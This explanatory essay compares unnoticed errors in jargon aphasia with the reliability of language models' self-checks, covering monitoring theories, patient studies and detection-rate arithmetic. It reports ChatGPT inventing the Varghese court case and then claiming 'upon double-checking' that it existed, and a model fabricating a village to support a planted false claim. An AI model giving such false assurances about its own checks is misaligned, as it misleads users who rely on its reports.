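# Unnoticed errors in jargon aphasia and the reliability of language models' self-checks

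## Jargon aphasia, confabulation and self-checks explained

Jargon aphasia is a language disorder after brain damage in which speech is fluent but largely unintelligible. The speech has a normal melody, but many of the words are wrong or are not real words. Bose, Höbler and Saddy (2018), in *Deciphering the mechanisms of phonological therapy in jargon aphasia*, recorded a conversation with AM, an 85-year-old man who had had two strokes fifteen years before. His account of a weekend spent watching the Queen's Jubilee on television began "I watched the /mægæziːn/ on the /hɛmp/" (roughly "magazine" and "hemp"). He said "tween" for "Queen", and at one point said she "was tooting herself".

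Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce fluent output that is wrong. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents that might allow a client's late claim against an airline. The results included a citation and an excerpt for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that does not exist. When Schwartz asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that two legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, carried it. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) penalised Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. He called the invented opinion's legal analysis "gibberish" and noted that its docket number belonged to another case and that the plaintiff's complaint changed from a wrongful death to an overbooked flight.

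Inventions of this kind still occur. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up witnesses and police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases of AI fabrication in US federal courts in the first quarter of 2026. Such counts cover inventions that reached a court, but don't measure how often a model would have confirmed its invention if the lawyer had asked.

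Many people with jargon aphasia do not notice that their speech has gone wrong, and ChatGPT approved a case that it had invented. The cause of the first failure may help predict when the second will happen, but researchers disagree about that cause. Some hold that speakers catch their errors by listening to themselves, with the system they use to understand other people. Others hold that the error signal arises inside the system that produces speech. The two views imply different patterns of lapses, which researchers can look for in models. Neither view began as a theory of language models, so any prediction about a model is an inference that only experiments on models can test.

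### Three forms of jargon

Marshall's *Therapy for People with Jargon Aphasia* sorts jargon by how much of it is real words. Semantic jargon is mostly real words in very odd combinations. A man known as RG, looking at a picture of a foot, began with the correct word, went on to "feets" and "the shoe itself", and ended with "but the knife seems more strenuous". Neologistic jargon contains many neologisms, which are non-words produced in place of the intended words, usually in sentences that are otherwise well formed but rather empty. FF, retelling *Cinderella*, said that characters "want to get our liggyburgers", and several of his other non-words were slight variations on the same sounds. Phonemic jargon is almost all non-words. When LT answered a question about his son in America, a listener could have recognised little beyond "his", "it" and "with".

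Marshall treats these forms as partly a scale of severity, with semantic jargon at the mild end, because non-words usually become rarer as a person recovers. Researchers don't all define the labels the same way. *Neologistic jargon aphasia and agraphia in primary progressive aphasia* reserves "phonemic" for wrong words that sound like the target and "neologistic" for non-words that don't sound like it. Some researchers count every non-word as a neologism, while others count only those that share fewer than half of the target's sounds.

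Much of normal speech survives in jargon aphasia. Intonation and stress usually remain intact, so a listener can tell a question from a statement and often a joke from a complaint. Marshall knew one speaker who could mimic the accents of her care staff in jargon. Most speakers use only the sounds of their own language and combine them into syllables the language allows. Many also keep some grammar, and even a neologism may carry the correct ending, although some researchers have found grammatical impairments. Neologisms tend to appear where a content word belongs, often after a pause, which suggests that the speaker searched for a word and failed to retrieve it but still produced the rest of the sentence.

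Jargon usually follows damage towards the back of the left hemisphere. This damage often spares the motor cortex, so the person may have no paralysis to draw attention to the stroke. Clinicians most often see jargon in Wernicke's aphasia, which combines fluent speech with poor comprehension, but the two only partly overlap. AM spoke neologistic jargon, but a standard test battery classed him as having conduction aphasia, in which comprehension is relatively spared and repetition is poor.

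### Unawareness and its exceptions

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own neurological deficit, here disordered speech. Speakers who have it do not try to correct themselves or show dissatisfaction with what they say, and they may be annoyed or mystified when others don't understand them. They can also fail to notice when they have said the right word, as when RG said "foot" but then went on to the shoe and the knife.

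Marshall attributes signs of anosognosia to "many (but not all)" speakers of jargon, and the exceptions matter for any theory of the cause. GF produced unintelligible neologistic jargon and could name almost none of the pictures in a test, yet she matched spoken words to pictures with 97% accuracy and often commented on her own failures to produce words. Good comprehension alone does not explain her awareness, because RMM also spoke neologistic jargon and understood single words well, but she made no attempt to repair her speech and seemed unaware that anything was wrong with it. Purcell and Sage (2018), in *Investigating the language, cognition and self-monitoring abilities of speakers with jargon output*, also found that the ability to monitor speech varied among the six speakers they studied, though only three could complete the full set of tests.

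It is uncertain how common this unawareness is. Carl Wernicke described it in the nineteenth century, but researchers have only recently begun to measure it in aphasia with standard assessments, as *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* points out. The usual tools are interviews and questionnaires, which require the abilities that aphasia damages. A person who gives a confused answer to "how is your speech?" may lack awareness or may not have understood the question. Marshall thinks that clinicians probably miss cases for this reason.

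An early explanation was psychological denial, in which the person protects a sense of self by refusing to acknowledge the damage. Another is that weak attention, memory or executive function (the planning and control of one's own thinking) stops the person from taking in that they have a deficit. Purcell and Sage lend the second explanation some support, since all their participants had previously unidentified cognitive deficits. However, neither explanation easily accounts for selective unawareness. Some patients recognise their paralysis but not their aphasia, and some notice their errors in writing but not in speech. General denial or generally weak attention should affect awareness of both. The selective cases suggest a fault in monitoring one particular function. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes a model of this sort for anosognosia generally, in which the brain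 fails to register a mismatch between intended and actual performance.

### Awareness, detection, location and correction

"Not noticing errors" can mean several things, and studies of both patients and models go wrong when they use one as a proxy for another. The table lists four abilities and their counterparts in models. A self-check is any procedure in which a model judges its own output without outside evidence, and it may involve any of the last three abilities.

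| Ability | In a speaker | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knows that their speech is disordered in general | Gives a correct general account of its own fallibility |
| Detection | Notices that a particular utterance was wrong | Marks a particular answer as wrong |
| Location | Picks out the word or sound that went wrong | Points to the first faulty step or phrase |
| Correction | Produces the intended word | Produces the right answer |

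Speakers can know they have aphasia and still miss nearly all of their errors. CM, another of the people in Marshall's chapter, did not deny that he had aphasia, but he was largely oblivious to his errors in naming pictures and depended on the other person's reactions to tell whether he was making sense. ChatGPT's replies to Schwartz show a similar pattern. In the exchange reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Schwartz asked for a source. ChatGPT apologized for earlier confusion, acknowledging that it could err, but then claimed that "upon double-checking" the nonexistent case was real. A model that readily agrees that language models invent citations may be no better at spotting an invented one.

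Whether a speaker detects errors also depends on when someone asks about them. Bose and colleagues presented AM's picture names to him aloud on a later day and asked whether each was correct. He judged 39 of 40 correctly, but in tests about a year later he could name only 11 of the same pictures. So he could tell right names from wrong ones when he wasn't speaking, but this doesn't show how much he noticed while he spoke.

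According to *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, people with conduction aphasia are aware of their errors and characteristically make several attempts to repair them. Repeated attempts at one word imply that the speaker has detected an error and located it, even if the right word never comes. But detecting an error is not always enough to correct it. GF knew that she was failing and still could not produce the words.

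Experimenters can separate detecting errors from correcting them more cleanly in models, because they can ask for each separately. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 grade-school arithmetic problems each and collected the wrong solutions. One prompt asked whether the solution was correct. Another asked the model to verify its solution and fix any errors without outside feedback, which is called intrinsic self-correction. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct more errors than it detects because a request to verify a solution encourages it to work through the problem again, and the second attempt can succeed even if the model never recognized that the first one failed.

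Telling a model where its error is helps when the location is accurate. In Li's paper, location hints made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku worse, but DeepSeek went from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30, so the abstract overstates the results when it describes the hints as harmful to all three models. The models also generated the hints themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong place. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors. Hints from a separate detector about the suspect passages raised this to 19.9%, a small gain. The model still failed to correct most of its errors, even when told that it had erred and roughly where.

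*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Models wrote their reasoning as separate numbered steps, and an outside judge with access to the right answers identified the wrong solutions. The model then looked for its first faulty step, and the program discarded that step and everything after it before letting the model continue. Correction succeeded 2.7 times as often when the retained steps were free of errors as when they still contained the first mistake, whose location was estimated by a consensus of three stronger models. The design borrows from research on how the healthy brain monitors its decisions, but the result is not evidence about aphasia. It does show why an experiment that reports only "self-correction" is hard to interpret, since a model that fails may have missed the error, looked in the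 wrong place or had no better answer to give.

### Confabulation and its neighbours

In a language model, a confabulation is a fluent, invented claim made where knowledge is missing, with no intent to deceive. The word comes from medicine, where it describes the false accounts that some people with brain damage give of their own history and situation, often to fill gaps in memory. This symptom differs from jargon because a confabulating patient may speak in clear sentences.

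"Hallucination" is the more common word for false output from models, but it is used too broadly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose restricting the word to confident incorrect answers. Under that definition, an answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" counts as expressed uncertainty, because its wording gives the reader a reason to check it.

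Kim and colleagues divide hallucinations further by rephrasing the question without adding hints, and by varying the instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. If any version produces the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge but failed to apply it. They call this a semantic illusion, after the puzzle about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", though they know the ark was Noah's. If no version produces the right answer, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.

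The researchers ran the test on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia and other short factual questions. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Much of the apparent confident invention therefore came from models that had not been invited to say they didn't know. The labels also depend on how many rephrasings are tried. Another rephrasing can always turn an apparent confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper bound. The labels become fairly stable after about ten rephrasings.

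*Varghese* fits the definition of a confabulation well enough. Under the stricter test, it is probably a confabulation, but this is unproven because Schwartz asked only a few questions and nobody reports having tried ten versions of them.

Unlike confabulation, lying involves saying something one knows to be false, and the same court case contains a clear example. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca told the court that he needed more time because he was away on vacation. He knew he was not away, and Castel treated the statement as knowingly false. The ChatGPT exchange can be explained without a comparable intention. A system that produces likely text, without a record of which cases exist, could have generated both the invented case and the assurance that it was real.

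Reasoning slips are a different kind of error. In an arithmetic word problem, the question supplies the facts and the model misuses them. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation mistakes. A model can sometimes find such a slip by going over the steps again. An invented court case has no steps to repeat, and if the model has no stored fact that contradicts it, the model may find nothing wrong on a second look. A good result on arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that a self-check would have caught *Varghese*.

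It also matters whether the model made the error itself (a natural error) or the experimenter inserted it into the model's text (a planted error). *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) has an example with both. The experimenters planted a false claim that placed The Hague in Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it and made up a village to support it, writing that "there is indeed a The Hague, a village in Nebraska". Among 363 answers in which this model followed such claims, 15.2% professed independent knowledge of them, or about 9% after the experimenters corrected for mislabelled cases.

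### Measuring a self-check

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Samanta and colleagues call the detection rate recall. Instead of the false-alarm rate, they report specificity, the share of correct answers that the check doesn't flag, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Li asked the models to judge only their wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's detection rate of 81.5% might reflect an ability to spot errors or just a tendency to call any solution incorrect.

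Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 of them are wrong. A check that catches 10% of the errors lets 180 through. If it also rejects 5% of the 800 correct answers, it passes 760 of them. The user receives 940 approved answers, of which 180, or 19.1%, are wrong. Without any check, 20% would be wrong, so an approved answer is barely more likely to be correct than an unchecked one. If the check caught 60% of the errors with the same rate of false alarms, it would pass 840 answers, of which 80, or 9.5%, would be wrong.

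| Check | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct answers rejected, of 800 | Answers passed | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Catches 10%, false alarms 5% | 20 | 40 | 940 | 180 (19.1%) |
| Catches 60%, false alarms 5% | 120 | 40 | 840 | 80 (9.5%) |
| Average rates from Samanta and colleagues | 151 | 201 | 648 | 49 (7.5%) |

The last row applies measured rates to the same imaginary answers. Samanta and colleagues found a detection rate of 75.7% and a specificity of 74.9%, or a false-alarm rate of 25.1%, across eight models and six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Of the checks in the table, this one leaves the smallest share of errors among the approved answers, but it rejects more correct answers than wrong ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected answers. Having a person review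 them takes time, while letting the model rewrite them unsupervised may spoil some that were right.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Wrong answers that pass the check make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all answers, and correct answers that pass make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The share of errors among approved answers is therefore *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]. Kim and colleagues call this the residual error rate and report it separately for each kind of error. When *d* equals *f*, the check flags right and wrong answers equally often, so the residual error rate stays at *e* even if the check flags many answers.

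By the same rule, a check rejects more correct answers for each error it catches when the model is more accurate. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a check with the rates in the last row would catch about 38 errors and reject about 238 correct answers, more than six false alarms for every error caught. Even so, only 1.7% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of all the answers.

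Many self-checks give a score instead of a verdict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a common method in which the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" before it produces either word. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. Turning scores into verdicts requires a cut-off, and a stricter one catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

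AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For a check that only says yes or no, the same definition gives (1 + *d* − *f*) / 2. The weak check in the example gets 0.525, barely above guessing, and the stronger one gets 0.775.

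A high AUROC does not guarantee useful true-or-false verdicts. If every correct answer scored 0.99 and every wrong one scored 0.95, the AUROC would be 1, the maximum. But a model that outputs "True" whenever the score is above 0.5 would label every wrong answer "True".

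## The view that speakers check themselves by listening

Comprehension-based monitoring is the view that speakers catch their errors by listening to themselves. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt developed it in the 1980s, and Ardi Roelofs later extended it and, in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defended it against its critics. The theory implies that people with jargon aphasia who can't understand others can't follow their own speech either, so they don't notice their errors.

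Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, who proposed the main rival theory, accept that speakers use comprehension to monitor what they say aloud. The dispute is about how speakers catch errors before saying them. Nozari and colleagues think speakers detect these errors through conflict, or close competition between candidate words or sounds, inside the production system. Roelofs finds it more plausible that one mechanism catches errors both before and after they are spoken. This argument appeals to economy, so it needs evidence that planned speech passes through comprehension.

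### From a drawing of a cat to the word

Suppose someone has to name a drawing of a cat. In WEAVER++, the computer model of word production that Roelofs uses, the task has four stages:

1. The speaker recognises the animal and selects the concept CAT.
2. The concept activates entries in the mental dictionary, and the speaker selects the lemma *cat*. A lemma holds a word's grammatical properties but not its sound.
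3. The speaker retrieves the word's form and its sounds, /k/, /æ/ and /t/, and arranges them into a syllable. The result is a phonological word, a plan that specifies the syllables and, in longer words, the stress.
4. The plan activates a motor programme for the syllable, and the speaker articulates it.

The inner loop starts from the plan made in stage 3. The sounds selected for speaking activate the corresponding sounds in the comprehension system, which recognises the word and its meaning before the speaker says it. The outer loop starts after stage 4, when the speaker hears their own voice, and uses the same comprehension system. A speaker who catches an error on the inner loop may be able to stop it from coming out, but one who catches it on the outer loop has already said it and can only repair it.

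Comprehension alone would miss many errors. If the speaker selects *dog* by mistake, both loops deliver a real English word with a clear meaning. Roelofs therefore added a comparison between what the speaker selected for production and what the comprehension system recognised. To detect a wrong word, the monitor checks whether the recognised lemma corresponds to the concept selected in stage 1. To detect a wrong sound, such as /g/ in place of /k/, it checks the recognised sounds against the word form retrieved in stage 3. A mismatch at either level signals an error. Levelt had not assumed a comparison at every level.

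The comparison also explains why checking oneself differs from checking someone else. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, give the example of a politician who said it would take time "to restore chaos and order". Listeners can catch that slip because it conflicts with what they know about the world. But a listener who hears "I fed the dog" cannot tell that the speaker meant the cat, because only the speaker can compare the words with the intention.

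Anyone who knows the language can hear that a neologism such as "liggyburgers" is not a word, whatever the speaker meant by it. If people monitor their speech by listening, neologisms should be among the easiest errors to catch, so it is puzzling that many speakers of neologistic jargon miss them.

### Errors caught before anyone could hear them

Speakers sometimes stop too soon after an error to have heard it. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite estimates that hearing a word, recognising the mistake and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds, yet speakers can interrupt themselves within 100 to 150 milliseconds. One speaker got no further than "v-", presumably on the way to "vertical", before changing to "horizontal". In one set of measurements the delays clustered at about 140 milliseconds and again roughly half a second later. This fits the idea that the inner loop catches some errors and the outer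 loop catches others. When Hartsuiker and Kolk simulated the two loops on a computer, they could reproduce the short delays only with the inner loop working.

Blocking the outer loop with noise gives a more direct test. Lackner and Tuller played noise loud enough that speakers couldn't hear themselves, and the speakers still detected errors. They did so faster than without the noise, as one would expect if they no longer waited to hear the word.

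The detailed figures that Gauvin and Hartsuiker report from this experiment are less favourable to the inner loop. Noise reduced the detection of errors in place of articulation, which is where in the mouth a sound forms (/p/ at the lips, /t/ behind the teeth), from 92% to 84%. For errors of voicing, which is whether the vocal folds vibrate (as in /b/ but not /p/), detection fell from 72% to 19%. An inner loop that inspects the plan should notice wrong voicing about as well as a wrong place. So the speakers probably caught most voicing errors by ear, and may have caught some place errors by touch, since speakers can feel where their lips and tongue are even under noise. Alternatively, many voicing errors may arise after the plan is complete, in the movements themselves.

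Silent speech avoids this difficulty because there is nothing to hear and little to feel. Postma and Noordanus found that people reported as many errors when they spoke silently as when they mouthed the words or spoke under noise. They reported more when they could hear themselves normally. However, experimenters cannot check whether people really made the silent errors they report.

A third kind of evidence comes from slips that speakers would be embarrassed to make. Motley, Camden and Baars gave people pairs of words that would turn into a taboo phrase if their first sounds were swapped. Participants made fewer of these slips than harmless ones. But their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was higher on the taboo pairs, even when they made no slip. They had apparently formed the taboo phrase internally and suppressed it.

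All of this supports checking before speech, but not necessarily checking by comprehension. A monitor inside the production system would also be fast and unaffected by noise, and could block a rude word. To support the listening theory in particular, an experiment has to find some sign of listening in inner speech.

How fast listeners recognise a word depends partly on its uniqueness point, the sound at which it diverges from every other word in the language. Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt tested whether this point also affects how speakers check words they have not said aloud. Participants saw pictures and, without speaking, pressed a button if the name contained a particular sound. Their response times depended on how far that sound was from the uniqueness point, although the uniqueness point did not affect how long they took to name the pictures aloud. A factor that affects how listeners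 recognise words therefore also affected a task without sound.

Gauvin and Hartsuiker suggest instead that the sounds of a word become more predictable as it unfolds, and that any system that processes sounds in sequence might respond faster to predictable ones. They also point out that the participants were silent, while the dispute is about what people do as they talk. Roelofs answers the second point with an experiment by Wheeldon and Levelt, in which people counted aloud while monitoring the sounds of a word they had translated in their heads. The counting didn't change the pattern of results. But people can count almost without thinking, and the numbers had nothing to do with the word they were monitoring. The experiment shows that people can monitor inner speech while talking, but not that they usually monitor the word they are about to say.

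Critics have also asked why speakers don't hear an echo if the planned and spoken versions of each word enter the same comprehension system a moment apart. Roelofs replies that the inner loop carries an abstract plan without phonetic detail, so it can't sound like an echo. His model also keeps the two versions in separate processing threads. The lack of phonetic detail explains the missing echo well enough, but the separate threads are a design choice that would need its own evidence.

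Eye movements seemed to provide evidence against the theory. People who hear "beaker" tend to look at a similar-sounding printed word such as "beaver". When Huettig and Hartsuiker had people name pictures with printed words nearby, people looked at the similar-sounding words only after they had started to speak. This suggested that they hadn't been listening to their inner speech. Roelofs objects that where people look depends on the task. In his own experiments, people looked away from a picture before naming it if they had to respond quickly to an arrow beside it. When the arrow appeared a second later, they looked away only after they had begun to speak. This is a fair reason to set the eye movements aside, but evidence that people listen to their plans in ordinary conversation is still missing.

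The outer loop has a problem too. If late catches come from hearing one's own voice, loud noise should reduce them. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that Nooteboom and Quené induced slips in healthy speakers and found that noise did not affect how many errors the speakers detected late. So the two clusters of interruptions may not correspond to the two loops.

### Comprehension and self-correction in groups of patients

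The classic types of aphasia seem to fit the theory. People with Wernicke's aphasia understand speech poorly and, according to several reports, are less aware of their language deficits than people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting. Conduction aphasia also fits, since people with it understand speech better and repeatedly repair their own speech. Marshall also thinks failed listening probably explains why some jargon speakers with poor comprehension don't notice their errors. One of them, PK, spoke neologistic jargon and could not tell speech sounds apart. But the types of aphasia also differ in the site of the damage and in how people speak, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.

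Measuring comprehension and self-correction in the same people is a better test. In *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia*, Dean, Della Sala and colleagues tested 48 people with aphasia in Italy and the UK. Each named 40 line drawings with no time limit and no feedback. When the first answer was wrong, the researchers looked for any sign that the person had noticed: another attempt, a description of the object, a comment on the failure, or a pause of two seconds or more before a further response. They excluded two people who had passed on every picture. On average, the other 46 showed such a sign after 56% of their errors.

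The people who understood single words better reacted to more of their errors. Because comprehension and naming ability tend to go together, Dean and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each with the other held constant. The standardised coefficient for comprehension was 0.48, so among people with equal naming ability, those one standard deviation better at comprehension had a self-correction rate about half a standard deviation higher on average. The coefficient for naming was 0.02, close to zero. This is the best group evidence for the listening theory.

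Dean and colleagues also measured general awareness, by comparing people's ratings of their everyday language difficulties with ratings by relatives or professional carers. General awareness was related to naming and not to comprehension, the reverse of their other result. People who were aware of their difficulties named an average of 24 of the 40 drawings, compared with 12 for those who were unaware, but the two groups understood single words about equally well. Unawareness was not significantly more common in any one type of aphasia, although only 11 people counted as unaware, too few to rule out a difference. So even if the listening theory explains whether people react to particular errors, it may not explain whether they know that their speech is disordered.

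Other researchers have found no relationship between comprehension and self-monitoring. Nickels and Howard studied 15 people with aphasia who made errors of sound. The participants' scores on comprehension tests were not related to the share of such errors or to the share that they tried to correct. Nozari and colleagues also found no correlation between comprehension and error detection.

The first of these results is weak evidence against the theory because the group was small. With 15 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.48, a study of that size would miss it more often than not. Roelofs also reanalysed the data and found that skill in producing speech sounds was correlated with skill in perceiving them, but this doesn't show that either skill is related to self-correction.

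Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Nozari and colleagues counted an error as detected only if the person tried to repair it or rejected it, as in "dog … No". Dean and colleagues also counted pauses and hesitations, and did not measure how reliably different raters would score the same recordings. They calculated the detection rate only for wrong first answers, with no false-alarm rate for correct ones, so someone who hesitated and commented after every answer would have scored very well.

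Using any of these results to decide between the theories raises a more basic problem. Roelofs objects that the patients Nozari and colleagues studied said their errors aloud before rejecting them, so the patients may simply have heard them. The same is true of the errors counted by Dean and colleagues, who left out every trial that began with a pause because the person might already have corrected something silently. Their measure therefore captures what people do after an audible error, when even Nozari and colleagues accept that comprehension plays a part. The correlation supports the outer loop but leaves open the dispute about the inner one.

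### Speaking and listening at the same time

Poor comprehension can't explain every case of unnoticed jargon. *Why Does Monitoring Fail in Jargon Aphasia* (Marshall and colleagues, 1998) describes four people whose self-monitoring failed even though they seemed to understand speech well enough to detect their errors. The listening theory could still be right if brain damage leaves such people with enough capacity to speak or to scrutinise speech, but not to do both at once, as self-monitoring requires. If so, they should notice more errors in a recording of themselves, when they only have to listen.

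*Attention and Anosognosia* (Shuren et al., 1995) describes a man who fits this prediction. He spoke phonemic jargon, but his comprehension was preserved. He was unaware of his errors when he had to speak and listen at the same time, but he could detect them in a recording. Shuren and colleagues attributed his unawareness to a reduced capacity to perform linguistic tasks simultaneously.

*Lack of Error Awareness in an Aphasic Patient* (Maher and colleagues, 1994) describes a man with only a mild comprehension problem who also recognised more of his errors in a recording than while speaking. His speech changed when the researchers played his voice back to him with a delay, so his hearing was influencing his speech as he talked. This makes a complete failure of feedback unlikely.

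Lack of capacity doesn't fully explain this man's error detection. He recognised still more errors in a recording of the examiner than in a recording of himself, though he was only listening in both cases and the demands on his attention should have been similar. Perhaps the examiner's errors were easier to hear, or the man was reluctant to find fault with himself. Some of the gap may be normal, since Gauvin and Hartsuiker note that healthy people also detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own. Maher and colleagues considered poor comprehension, failed feedback, reduced attention and psychological denial, and concluded that none of these alone could account for his performance.

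Listening to a recording involves fewer tasks than speaking, and it also happens later, when the speaker no longer has the intended word in mind and may already have heard the utterance once. Shenker, Wylie and colleagues (2004), in *On-line anosognosia*, described a similar gap outside language. A man was unaware of his involuntary jerking movements as they happened but noticed them on a delayed video. He had no sensory deficit, and they suspected a fault in feed-forward signals, which carry information about a movement before any sensation returns from it. Similarly, in speech, a strong expectation of the intended word might keep speakers from noticing what they actually said. If so, the gap between live and recorded judgements would have little to do with capacity.

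Evidence on whether general mental resources matter is patchy. Dean and colleagues found no relationship between self-correction and a test of executive function in which people predict where a coloured dot will appear next. This is some evidence against Roelofs's proposal that executive control governs the comparison process. But the test measures how well people detect and apply rules, not how well they divide their attention, so the result is little evidence against the capacity explanation. In Purcell and Sage's small group, the three people who monitored their speech better also scored near the top at telling sounds apart and repeating words. Their skill at telling sounds apart suggests that they monitored by listening, but repeating words also requires producing speech.

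Sampson and Faroqi-Shah tested the outer loop by having five speakers of jargon judge their own productions with and without masking noise. Marshall reports that all but one did worse in the noise. Those four must have been monitoring themselves partly by listening, but they still missed many errors without the noise. The five speakers' comprehension scores didn't predict how well they monitored, though with so few people a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant.

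G., a man with Broca's aphasia, showed the opposite pattern. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that he monitored himself equally well with and without noise, while healthy speakers did worse with noise. He seems to have relied on an internal channel, while most of the jargon speakers relied at least partly on an external one. The jargon speakers' inner loop may have been damaged, or they may not have been attending to it. The noise experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Training people to judge their own speech under gradually increasing demands might, because it should help only if the problem is attention, but Marshall knew of no report of such a treatment.

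The listening theory also suggests predictions for language models, though its proponents did not make them. If a model evaluates its own answers with the same abilities it uses on other text, its accuracy in judging its own work should rise and fall with its accuracy in judging similar work by others. The capacity explanation suggests that a separate check after the answer is complete should catch more errors than monitoring during writing. And if models show something like the gap between the patient's recording and the examiner's, they should catch more errors in an answer presented as someone else's. Experimenters have tested this last prediction directly.

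### The woman who could not recognise sounds

A patient with auditory agnosia poses the reverse problem for the theory. Her hearing was physically intact, but she had almost completely lost the ability to understand speech and other sounds. She did badly at identifying familiar melodies and the sounds of a kiss, typing and a cow's moo. She still corrected, or tried to correct, many of her errors of sound, although the simplest form of the theory predicts that she should have been unable to notice her own errors.

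Roelofs explains her case by saying that brain damage had blocked sound from outside but left the inner of the two loops intact. He has independent evidence for this, because she was fairly good at picking out pictures and other visual items whose names rhymed, which requires inner speech but no hearing. People can therefore monitor their own speech without understanding others well. Understanding others is also not enough, since someone with damage to the comparison process could understand speech but not notice when their own words differed from what they had meant to say.

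Gauvin and Hartsuiker mention that the woman corrected errors of sound but ignored errors of meaning. This fits less well, because if her inner loop fed planned words into an intact comprehension system, she should have been able to understand them and notice the wrong ones. Roelofs's model allows separate comparisons at different levels, so he could say that she had lost the comparison for meaning and kept the one for sound. That is possible, but it requires a second lesion, and the only evidence for that lesion is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

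With these additions, the theory can accommodate every combination of comprehension and self-monitoring.

| Understands others | Notices own errors | Explanation available to the theory | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Yes | Comprehension and comparison both work | GF |
| Poorly | No | Damage affects both loops | PK |
| Well | No | The comparison fails, or capacity is too limited | RMM |
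| Poorly | Yes | Outside sound is blocked but the inner loop works | The woman with auditory agnosia |

The last two combinations would have refuted the simple version. Roelofs makes the revised version even harder to refute by arguing that damage should impair self-monitoring less than it impairs comprehension of others. In his model, the concepts, words and sounds selected for speaking directly activate their counterparts in the comprehension system, whereas it has to decode another person's speech from sound alone. His argument follows reasonably from the model's design, but it weakens the theory's first piece of clinical evidence. If self-monitoring is so well protected, poor comprehension of others no longer straightforwardly explains why people with Wernicke's aphasia miss their own errors.

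It also means that a positive correlation in a group study, such as the one Dean and colleagues found, counts in favour of the theory, but a null result doesn't count against it. Roelofs stays within these limits, saying only that the patient data permit no strong conclusions and that the theory remains viable.

The claim that the comparison is damaged is the weakest part of the defence, because researchers have no accepted way to measure the comparison separately from self-monitoring. It is also hard to reconcile with RMM's abilities. She could tell real words from non-words when other people said them, and she could match spoken words to pictures, which involves comparing a recognised word with a concept. Her ability to recognise non-words should have let her hear that her own neologisms were wrong without comparing them with anything. Defenders of the theory must therefore assume either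 a failure confined to her own speech or a lack of capacity while speaking. Researchers can at least test the second explanation with recordings.

The revised theory still requires some working route from planned or spoken words into the comprehension system, though it does not require good comprehension of other people. Roelofs would therefore find it very hard to explain a person who caught their own errors of sound but could neither understand speech nor judge whether the names of two pictures rhymed. The woman with auditory agnosia corrected herself, but she passed the rhyming test, so she is not such a case.

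## The view that speech production supplies its own error signal

RMM, the woman who never tried to repair her jargon, scored over 90% on tests of hearing and understanding words. Marshall notes that her speech also lacked the hesitations that might show she had caught an error just before saying it. She often became irate when people failed to understand her, and she had rejected earlier speech therapy.

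Theories of production-based monitoring hold that error signals arise inside the system that produces speech. If they are right, good hearing can't help a speaker notice her errors when her production system is too damaged to generate those signals. The same damage could then cause both RMM's jargon and her unawareness of it.

Her writing is a problem for this explanation. She could write almost no picture names correctly, so her written production was badly damaged too, but she clearly monitored it. She may have noticed her mistakes by reading her words back, since they stay on the page. That would be checking by comprehension, which she failed to do with her speech.

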